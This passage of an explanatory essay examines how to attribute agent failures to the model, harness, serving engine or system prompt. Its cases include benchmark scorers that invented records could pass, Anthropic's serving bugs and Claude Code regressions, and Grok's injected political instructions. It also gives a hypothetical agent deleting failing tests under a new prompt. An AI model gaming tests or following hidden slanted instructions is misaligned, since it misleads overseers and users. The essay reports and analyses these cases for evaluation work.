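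Only the weights mapping gives a clear boundary, but it is the wrong one for separating a model from its harness. It is more workable to attribute each decision separately than to assign whole layers. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this approach in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, after noticing something odd about a benchmark that some of them had built.

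ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect records from an unreliable data service modelled on trade statistics. The agent must fetch every page, retry after temporary faults, remove duplicates, drop rows that contain only totals, and submit the result. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude, models from unrelated developers, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

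The harness retried, removed duplicates, dropped totals, turned pages and submitted the records, so the model only had to fill in a few slots in a template. The scorer was also faulty. It checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it, but not the records, so a set of invented records got the same score as the correct set.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues defined three levels according to who owns these decisions:

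- At L0 the harness makes all of them.
- At L1 the harness handles the paging and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault.
- At L2 the model makes all of them, and also has to write out the cleaned records itself.

They then ran seven models on the duplicates task at L0 and L2, five times each, and graded every run both with the original scorer and by comparing the submitted records with the true records. The comparison gives an F1 score, which is 1 when the agent submits every correct record and nothing else, and 0 when it submits no correct records.

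| | Original scorer | Comparison with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| L0: harness decides | All seven models at 0.987 | All seven models at 1.000 |
| L2: model decides | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

At L0 all seven models' submissions were identical byte for byte, so no scorer could have told the models apart. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues stress that both repairs are necessary. That is true for a fair ranking, but moving the decisions was enough to make the models' results differ. The old scorer graded those differences badly. For example, it gave GPT-5 0.768 for a perfect set of records and Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for a submission with nothing correct.

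In a larger L2 experiment with eight models, five tasks and ten runs per task, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. At L1, where the harness wrote the file, Llama obtained about 83% of the records. At L2 it fetched rows but then submitted an empty set, so it failed at copying out the data rather than at dealing with faults. Llama also scored zero through a second provider that stored its weights at a different precision, so the team could rule out the first provider's weight precision as the cause.

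Giving the model a decision can therefore also give it routine work. A sixth task had 750 records at about 54 tokens each, so a complete answer would have needed about 40,000 tokens, but the models had a budget of 6,000 or 12,000. No model could have scored above 0.46, whatever it decided, so the team left the task out of the ranking.

L1 isolates a single choice, but in 120 runs with three models, no model ever chose to skip. Retrying carried no penalty, so the test revealed nothing. The study draws a condition from this that applies well beyond trade data. A score supports a claim about a model only if the harness leaves the model every decision the test is meant to measure, and the model's choices vary and affect the result. If the harness makes some of those decisions, the evaluator can either give them to the model or report the score as belonging to the whole agent.

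The same bookkeeping works for Codex, using Bolin's description.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which command to run | The model |
| Which folders a shell command may change | The harness, under the user's settings |
| What a third-party tool may change | The provider of that tool |
| The order of the system message, tools and instructions in the prompt | The API service |
| When to shorten a long conversation | The harness, at a set limit |
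| What the shortened version keeps | The API service |
| When the turn is finished | The model, by returning a message with no tool call |

Two engineers could fill in such a table separately and compare their answers. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model read the source code of their three harnesses. In each of three attempts, it assigned 13 or 14 of the 15 decisions correctly. Several decisions in the Codex table are attributed to neither the model nor the harness, so a two-way split would have misassigned them.

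Identifying which part of an agent made a decision does not explain why it made that decision. On the duplicates task, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 of 30 runs it eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same call four to nine times, then gave up and submitted nothing. The model chose to repeat the call, but it was following the service's error message, which was marked "retry: true", as messages for temporary faults were. An evaluator could remove that marker and rerun the task to measure its effect.

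### A harness that seldom calls its model

Jung and Son built a harness that could do almost everything without a language model. Their agent plays a version of Battleship on an 8-by-8 board. It has 40 shots to hit 14 ship cells, can ask up to 15 questions, and receives observations that are wrong about a tenth of the time. They added four layers in turn. The belief layer keeps 500 guesses about where the ships are and fires at the cell most likely to contain one. The planning layer simulates possible shots and questions and picks the one that should narrow the possibilities most. The reflection layer tracks how accurate the agent's predictions are and applies a preset correction when they stay poor. The fourth layer lets a small language model write that correction instead.

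| Layers | Turns that call the model | Games won, of 54 | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Belief and planning | 0% | 74.1% | 11.9 |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 0% | 57.4% | 8.0 |
| With reflection switched on | 0% | 55.6% | 8.0 |
| With corrections from the model | 4.3% | 53.7% | 8.9 |

Planning had the largest effect, and it didn't use a language model. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly (37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9), though Jung and Son say they don't. Even so, the difference between 27 and 40 wins is unlikely to be chance. The last three rows correspond to 31, 30 and 29 wins. Each step changed the total by one game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model helped or hurt.

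The drop from 74.1% to 57.4% happened before the reflection layer had done anything. Adding that layer also changed the rules for asking questions, which Jung and Son acknowledge as a confound. So two layers interfered with each other even in a harness designed to keep them separate.

The 4.3% depends on the harness's rules for calling the model, so it doesn't measure the model's share of the work. The harness calls the model only if confidence has been low for several turns, enough time has passed since the last correction, and a simulation predicts an improvement. The order of the layers matters too, because the model came last, when the harness had already done the planning. In a separate comparison, language models played without any of these layers. Two models without step-by-step reasoning won no games, the small reasoning model GPT-5 nano won 29.6%, and GPT-5 mini won 77.8%, about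 as many as the planning harness. Either a good planner or a good enough model could play this game, so how much the model contributes depends on what the harness already does.

Jung and Son also explain why this kind of measurement is hard to repeat on an ordinary agent. Their layers are separate pieces of code, so removing one should leave the others unchanged. In Codex, a single reply from the model may contain a plan, a response to the last error and a choice of tool. Removing the request for a plan from the prompt could also change the other two. An ownership table can therefore assign a decision to the model, but it can't divide up what the model does within one call.

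### The harness as a controller

Agents often go wrong gradually, but the four mappings and an ownership table show little about change over time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues borrow from control theory, the engineering of systems, such as thermostats, that measure a result and adjust their next action. They treat the harness as the controller and the model as a policy, a partly random rule for choosing an action based on its input.

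At step *t* the agent has a state *s*ₜ, which includes its full history and any saved notes. The harness selects part of this state, *c*(*s*ₜ), and gives the model only that part as context. The model returns an action *a*ₜ, the outside world returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the harness combines *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ into the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues define three quantities for describing such a loop:

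- **Stability:** the agent's expected distance from its goal does not grow from one step to the next.
- **Context drift:** how far the contents of the context window have moved from the original task.
- **Control lag:** the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. If a tool fails at step 12 and the model first hears of it at step 15, the lag is three.

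They also propose measurements that could be taken from an agent's logs, such as how often the agent recovers within five steps of an error and what fraction of the relevant files and tests is still in its context. These would be useful because a final score can't show where a run began to fail. They did not take these measurements in their experiment, and for most coding tasks there is no agreed way to measure distance from the goal.

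Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute stability, drift and control lag to the harness, but they do not fully prove that all three belong there. They define stability as an average over the actions the model might take, so a different model can change it while the harness stays the same. Drift also depends on the model, because the context window contains the model's earlier output. Control lag is the one most plausibly a property of the harness, since it is measured only until the correction arrives. They accept that a better model causes fewer faults, but they hold that the response to a fault belongs to the controller and does not improve with the model. GPT-4o's paging error is a counterexample. The harness passed on the same rejection in all 30 runs, and the agent recovered only when the model tried another page number. At L0, the harness handled paging, so the model would not have had to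 choose a page number.

Other researchers draw the diagram differently. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) treats the model as the "plant", the engineers' word for the thing being controlled, such as a boiler controlled by a thermostat. Its companion paper, *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026), uses the same kind of loop to improve an agent rather than to evaluate it. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes work that treats the model itself as a dynamical system, with an outside controller that monitors and corrects its output. In *HarnessMDP* (2026), the policy is in the harness, which uses records of past runs to learn what operation to carry out next. An evaluator who assumed that all learned behaviour comes from the model and all fixed rules from the harness would misattribute that agent's decisions.

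## Serving faults: the Claude errors of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began complaining that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic confirmed in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) that bugs had affected some replies. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models. This attribution is about as clear as one can be for a language model, because the question was whether the fault lay in the weights or the inference engine, and an exact rule separates the two.

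### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, and Anthropic's standard is that users should get equivalent quality from all three.

| Fault | Began | Models | Published extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August | Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the roll-out by 18 September |
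| Stray characters in replies | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | None | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None | Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The misdirected requests reached servers set up for a forthcoming one-million-token context window. Their number jumped on 29 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. The routing was also "sticky", so if someone's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably would too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking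 at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up the engine occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

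### How an engine can lose the likeliest token

The third fault was in sampling, the step where the engine picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the engine should always pick the most likely token.

Engines usually discard unlikely tokens before sampling one, because otherwise they would occasionally pick an absurd one. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Anthropic uses, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Both methods require finding the most likely tokens, which is slow when the vocabulary is large and spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate top-k operation. One such method divides the tokens into equal chunks, takes the most likely token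 from each and sorts only those. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* extends this method.

In the earlier example of the web shop's discount rule, the model has produced `if total` and the next token will probably be a comparison sign. The table uses invented probabilities, eight candidate tokens, four chunks and *k* = 4. The last three columns give the chance that the engine picks each token after discarding some of the candidates.

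| Chunk | Token | Model's probability | Exact top-k | Approximate top-k | Approximate top-k with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `>=` | 0.700 | 74% | 75% | 0 |
| 1 | `<` | 0.040 | 4% | 0 | 15% |
| 2 | `>` | 0.150 | 16% | 16% | 56% |
| 2 | `!=` | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `==` | 0.060 | 6% | 6% | 22% |
| 3 | `+` | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | `<=` | 0.020 | 0 | 2% | 7% |
| 4 | `-` | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

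The approximation drops `<`, because a more likely token shares its chunk, and keeps `<=` instead. This hardly matters, and the approximation can't drop `>=`, because the most likely token overall is also the most likely in its chunk. In the last column, the operation has returned the wrong token from chunk 1. The engine now picks `>` more than half the time, even though the weights haven't changed and still give `>=` a probability of 0.7. When it picks `>`, a customer who spends exactly 100 euros gets no discount.

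Anthropic's approximate operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the engine handles together). A workaround for an older problem had been hiding this fault. The models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit number format, while the TPU's processor works in 32 bits, and XLA, the TPU's compiler, can convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. In December 2024 Anthropic added the workaround for a case of this problem at temperature 0. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the fault in the approximate operation.

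GCC's maintainers would probably assign these two problems to different parties. A compiler setting, on by default, permits the conversion to 32 bits, so code that needed matching precision relied on something that wasn't guaranteed. But an operation meant to find the most likely tokens is broken under any interpretation if it misses the top one. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, accepted a small loss of efficiency, and worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

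### Why it looked like a worse model

Users could see only the text, where a `>` in place of `>=` looks like careless reasoning, and the displayed model name had not changed. Because of the sticky routing, one person could get a run of bad answers while a colleague saw none. Anthropic also felt the need to deny that it lowers quality when demand is high. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the detailed explanation but thought that Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had been notably damaged.

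Anthropic's tests had missed the drop in quality. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades only the finished task can miss many wrong tokens. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations they would have needed to reproduce the faults. The symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change. Testing the model in isolation would not have revealed the routing fault. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the live service.

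Anthropic's engineers confirmed the compiler fault by reducing the problem to a short program that ran only the top-k operation. The program returned the right tokens on an ordinary processor but could return wrong ones on a TPU, so nobody had to judge whether Claude's answers were good. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* later showed that suitable tests could be generated from the definition of top-k sampling, without using Anthropic's program. The fault was easier to find once it had been announced, but the definition contained everything the test needed.

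The evidence for the rest is weaker. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. McAllister does not explain why servers configured for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. Because Claude's weights are private, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for all of it.

### Identical requests, different replies

A correct engine often gives different outputs for the same prompt, so a difference alone isn't enough to show a fault. Some of the variation is deliberate, since sampling is random, but replies vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different completions when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 completions were the same for the first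 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order varies because an engine handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the difference looks random to them. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ as well. Many engineers instead blame the parallel parts of a GPU for finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models, because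 a GPU that repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that developers of SGLang, an open-source inference engine, built on this work.

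None of the 80 completions is evidence of a broken engine, just as neither 49 nor 50 was a bug in the rounding example from GCC. To detect a broken engine, an evaluator has to use a deterministic mode, compare the probabilities directly while allowing for rounding, or first collect enough replies to measure the rerun noise.

### The same weights at different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it, and anyone with enough hardware can run a reference copy. In August 2025 Willison listed scores for one open-weight model on a single test, which ranged from 93.3% to 36.7% depending on the host. The lowest score came from CompactifAI, which offers heavily compressed versions of open models, so the weights themselves had probably changed.

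Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had enough complaints about tool calls that it began testing other companies' services. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent about 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those of its own API. One measure is agreement on when to call a tool, as an F1 score. The other is the share of calls that fit the tool's required format. These are some of the results for the model K2-0905 in November 2025:

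| Host | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format | Agreement with Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot AI's own API averaged only 84% agreement, so the company accepts any score above 80%. Together's agreement score was acceptable by that standard, though it would have looked like a fault without the baseline. Together's weakness was the format of its calls. Groq's calls were formatted well, but its agreement score was too low.

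vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how one developer tracked down such a gap. On vLLM, another open-source engine, the same model produced only 218 valid tool calls, against well over 1,200 on Moonshot's API. The developer built the prompt by hand, sent it to the engine directly, and most of the failures disappeared. So the trouble was in the way vLLM formatted the conversation. It left out the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model simply carried on with plain text. It also turned empty messages into a piece of programming notation that ended up in the prompt. A third fault was in the code that read the output, which threw away usable calls if their identifiers lacked an expected prefix. After repairs to the prompt format, the count rose to 1,007, and agreement with Moonshot's API was 83.6%, about the same as Moonshot's agreement with itself.

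Another 318 calls still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer, which restricts sampling to tokens that fit the offered tools. The perfect score in the table's first row therefore measures Moonshot's service, including the Enforcer. An evaluator who used that service as the reference would overestimate the reliability of the weights.

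A better reference is a plain deployment of the published weights with every setting recorded. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced one in August 2026. It runs the official weights itself, gives each host the same three tests (tool calls, hard questions and recall from long documents), and reports the host's score as a percentage of the reference score. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less on the hard questions because they limited reply length and cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

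In November 2026, Artificial Analysis compared Kimi K3 hosts and found a much narrower spread, from 95% at Databricks to 101% at Parasail and Together AI. That doesn't prove hosts have improved since the K2 results, because the model and the tests both changed. Artificial Analysis's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* also describes each result as a dated snapshot, since a host can change its settings the next day.

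In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores it investigated to wrong sampling settings. Its newer test suite begins by checking that a host enforces the right ones. The suite also includes a long mathematics test, because some memory faults and losses of precision show up only in long replies. Running the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. For an evaluator with less time, the minimum is to record the host, the date, the sampling settings and the output limit next to the score.

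### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A host might also answer some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one. No single reply would give this away, so auditors look for statistical traces over many replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests an audit needs:

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that a reply from the substitute is recognisable as such, and δ is the risk the auditor will accept of missing the substitution. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, half of its replies are recognisable and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, 60 requests are enough. If only a tenth of its replies are recognisable, the auditor needs 300 requests.

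Avoiding false accusations is hard because honest hosts also differ from each other, for all the reasons above. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) addresses this by calculating how probable each reply would be under the claimed model. Changing the temperature shifts these probabilities predictably, but a different model writes some replies that stay improbable at every temperature. In a trial with 143,955 replies, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the requests went to a substitute model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A single audit therefore provides useful evidence but is not enough to establish that a host has substituted a model. Outsiders cannot use the method to check Claude because it requires the claimed model's probabilities.

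With closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) does this using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17% would still be compatible with that result, assuming the comparisons were independent.

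Lower precision is harder to classify because it is neither a new model nor merely a new engine. A host can save money by quantising a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits. The engine then runs different weights under the same model name. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested whether an auditor could detect a drop from 16-bit to 4-bit weights and found that it depended on the questions and on the model. A service can thus pass an identity test and still give worse answers than the published weights would.

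### A correct engine and a wrong answer

All these checks compare a service with the computation that the model's weights define. Suppose the weights in the discount example had given `>` a probability of 0.7 and `>=` only 0.15. Every correct engine would then usually produce the wrong rule, and a reference run would accurately show that the engine was working. The evaluator could rule out the compiler and the host as causes, but could not learn from the arithmetic which sign the model should have preferred.

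## Changed instructions and product code: Grok in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

An agent can get worse even when the inference engine computes every token correctly, if the harness starts sending the model something different. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it was writing worse code, much as Claude's users had complained the summer before. This time Anthropic found no fault in the inference engine and traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had given similar explanations twice in 2025, after its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May and praised Hitler in July.

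Companies have a reason to prefer explanations that blame instructions or product code. They can delete a bad instruction in minutes, while a fault in the weights may require retraining and affects every customer who uses the model. So it matters whether anyone outside the company can check these explanations.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The dates below come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published in April 2026.

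| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code sends a reasoning-effort setting with each request. At higher settings the model reasons more, which usually improves the result but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had given slightly worse results in its own tests but was much faster on most tasks. The software worked as intended, and users could switch back with a command. Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored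 high effort and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

The discarded reasoning was a bug in the usual sense, because the code did not do what its authors intended. The harness normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's servers cache recent input, which makes the next call cheaper, but they drop it after a period of inactivity. To save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the engineers meant the harness to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it repeated the clearing request on every later turn, so only the latest block of reasoning survived. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost.

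Suppose the web-shop agent had worked out the right discount rule from the failing test and corrected it before lunch. After lunch, the model would receive the edit without the reason for it, and might undo it or reread the same files. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The shortened input also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster.

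Anthropic added the instruction to write less because Opus 4.7 is wordier than its predecessor. The new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After complaints came in, the engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. In one of these evaluations, scores fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

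That 3% drop is the only measured effect Anthropic published for any of the three changes. The company did not give the number of runs or the results of the other evaluations. If engineers run enough evaluations, one will probably show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop.

The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API from their own software. They did affect Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. The faults were in the harness, and Willison (2026) rightly concluded in that sense that "the models themselves were not to blame". But two of the three changes were attempts to compensate for the models' overlong reasoning and wordiness, so the models' behavior partly prompted the changes to the harness.

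### Why the cause took weeks to find

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and removed the last of the three changes on 20 April. Each change had affected a different group of users at a different time, so the complaints together gave the vague impression that Claude had become worse everywhere. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

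The caching bug was especially hard to find. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, a condition few automatic tests would create, and it had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also complicated the search. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers who tested the public version therefore often saw nothing wrong, and they needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

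Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get, and plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. An outside evaluator can do something similar by testing the public version at its default settings, recording the version number and reasoning effort, and including some sessions that pause and resume.

### Swapping the prompt and swapping the model

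An evaluator who suspects that a changed prompt caused a behaviour can give the same model its old prompt and see whether the behaviour stops, or give a different model the new prompt and see whether the behaviour appears. Both comparisons need enough runs to rule out random variation between runs.

Suppose a new system prompt for the web-shop agent strongly emphasizes leaving no test failing, and the agent then starts deleting failing tests. The numbers in this table are invented.

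| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 deletions in 100 runs | 20 deletions in 100 runs |
| Other model | 0 deletions in 100 runs | 0 deletions in 100 runs |

The deletions required both the new prompt and the original model, so both were causes. The original model deleted nothing under the old prompt, and the other model deleted nothing under the new one. The new prompt was the trigger, and the original model had a disposition to delete tests under such a prompt. A disposition is a tendency that shows only in certain conditions, as sugar's tendency to dissolve shows only when it gets wet.

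This is why nobody can divide the blame for such an incident into percentages. Restoring the old prompt would prevent 20 deletions and replacing the model would also prevent 20, which makes 40, though only 20 happened. The interaction accounts for the excess. If *r* is the number of deletions, the interaction is

*r*(original, new) − *r*(original, old) − *r*(other, new) + *r*(other, old) = 20 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 20

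Researchers with many tasks can also estimate how much the results vary with the model, the harness and their interaction, but a single incident gives them only these four cells.

If the second model also deleted 20 tests under the new prompt, the prompt would be enough to explain the deletions, at least for these two models. If the original model had already been deleting 20 tests under the old prompt, the new prompt would not be the cause, and the evaluator would have to look for another.

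Almost any model will produce almost any text under some prompt, so it means little to say that a model was disposed to do what it did. The claim means more if several other models behave well when given the same prompt. This second comparison is easy to skip because the first already shows how to stop the behaviour.

Anthropic made both comparisons for the instruction to write less, but only with its own models. The instruction lowered the scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 by the same 3%, so the interaction on that evaluation was about zero, and the drop can be explained without anything peculiar to Opus 4.7. But models from one developer may behave similarly, and a model from another company would have made a better comparison. Anthropic compared the two reasoning effort settings before it changed the default but published no scores. It also published no before-and-after measurement for the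 caching bug. The attribution to the bug is still convincing, because an engineer can see from a request that the reasoning is missing, without judging the model's answer.

### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok on the social network X for a player's statistics. Grok gave a figure, then started discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Other users got similar digressions all afternoon. In *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, 404 Media asked researchers to guess the cause before xAI had explained it.

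Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta suspected the system prompt. He argued that if xAI had changed the weights, Grok would have raised the subject only in answer to relevant questions, and the change would have taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also mentioned the prompt, but thought that careless fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) could have had the same effect. He recalled that Anthropic had once modified Claude so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers. That example weakens Guzdial's argument because it shows that changing the model itself can also cause digressions.

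xAI's explanation came a day later. According to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an employee. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the bot around the clock. It did not publish the instruction itself.

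When users asked, Grok produced a version of the instruction, which was to treat "white genocide" as real and to reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". The article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns that this is poor evidence, since language models often make things up. The wording would explain the digressions, but Grok could also have composed it from news reports about them.

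Without the instruction, outsiders could make neither comparison. For this reason, Kröger and Barkett (2025) had to leave the May prompt out of *Don't Change My View*, their study of hidden political instructions. They tested a way to detect such a change from the outside. An auditor asks a chatbot the same open-ended questions on two dates, several times each, and software turns every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then measures the average similarity between the two batches, and repeatedly shuffles replies between them to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. With Grok 4, the method detected all 37 changes from xAI's published prompt to a version with a conservative Christian slant, and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons without a change. All 37 used the same altered prompt, so the result is little evidence of how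 well the method would detect subtler changes.

The method assumes that the model stays fixed. If xAI had retrained Grok between the two dates, that could also have set off the alarm. A spelling mistake in the prompt can set it off too. The method is therefore good for detecting a change, but the auditor still has to find out what changed.

An incident in February 2025 had been much easier to attribute. Users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee, said that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and presented this as proof that open prompts work. Anyone with access to the model could have tested the instruction.

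### Grok in July 2025

By July, xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, and over the 4 July weekend it added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Antisemitic posts followed (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction the same day. The instruction seemed the obvious cause of the posts.

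xAI blamed something else. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it wrote that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed code upstream of the bot, meaning code that prepares the model's input. Obsolete code then added old instructions to the prompt for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X. *Groks instructies*, a web page with a copy of the whole statement, lists eleven of them. xAI tried removing lines and named three as the main causes:

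- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already said.

Of the other eight, one described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically yourself, and another told it not to defer to mainstream authority or media. The rest included instructions to cite no links, admit guesses and reply in the language of the post. According to xAI, the three lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

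xAI's statement called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which is true in the sense that nobody had changed the weights. xAI also made the same-model comparison by deleting the lines and simulating the threads that had set off the worst replies, and it reported that the problem was gone. It gave no numbers and didn't say whether any of the three lines would have been enough alone. Testing every combination of the three lines would take eight prompts, while testing every combination of all eleven would take 2,048.

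xAI added that no other service using its models was affected. Users could still talk to Grok in its private tab after xAI froze the account on X, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other services did not normally reply to public threads full of provocations. They differed from the X bot in their input as well as their instructions.

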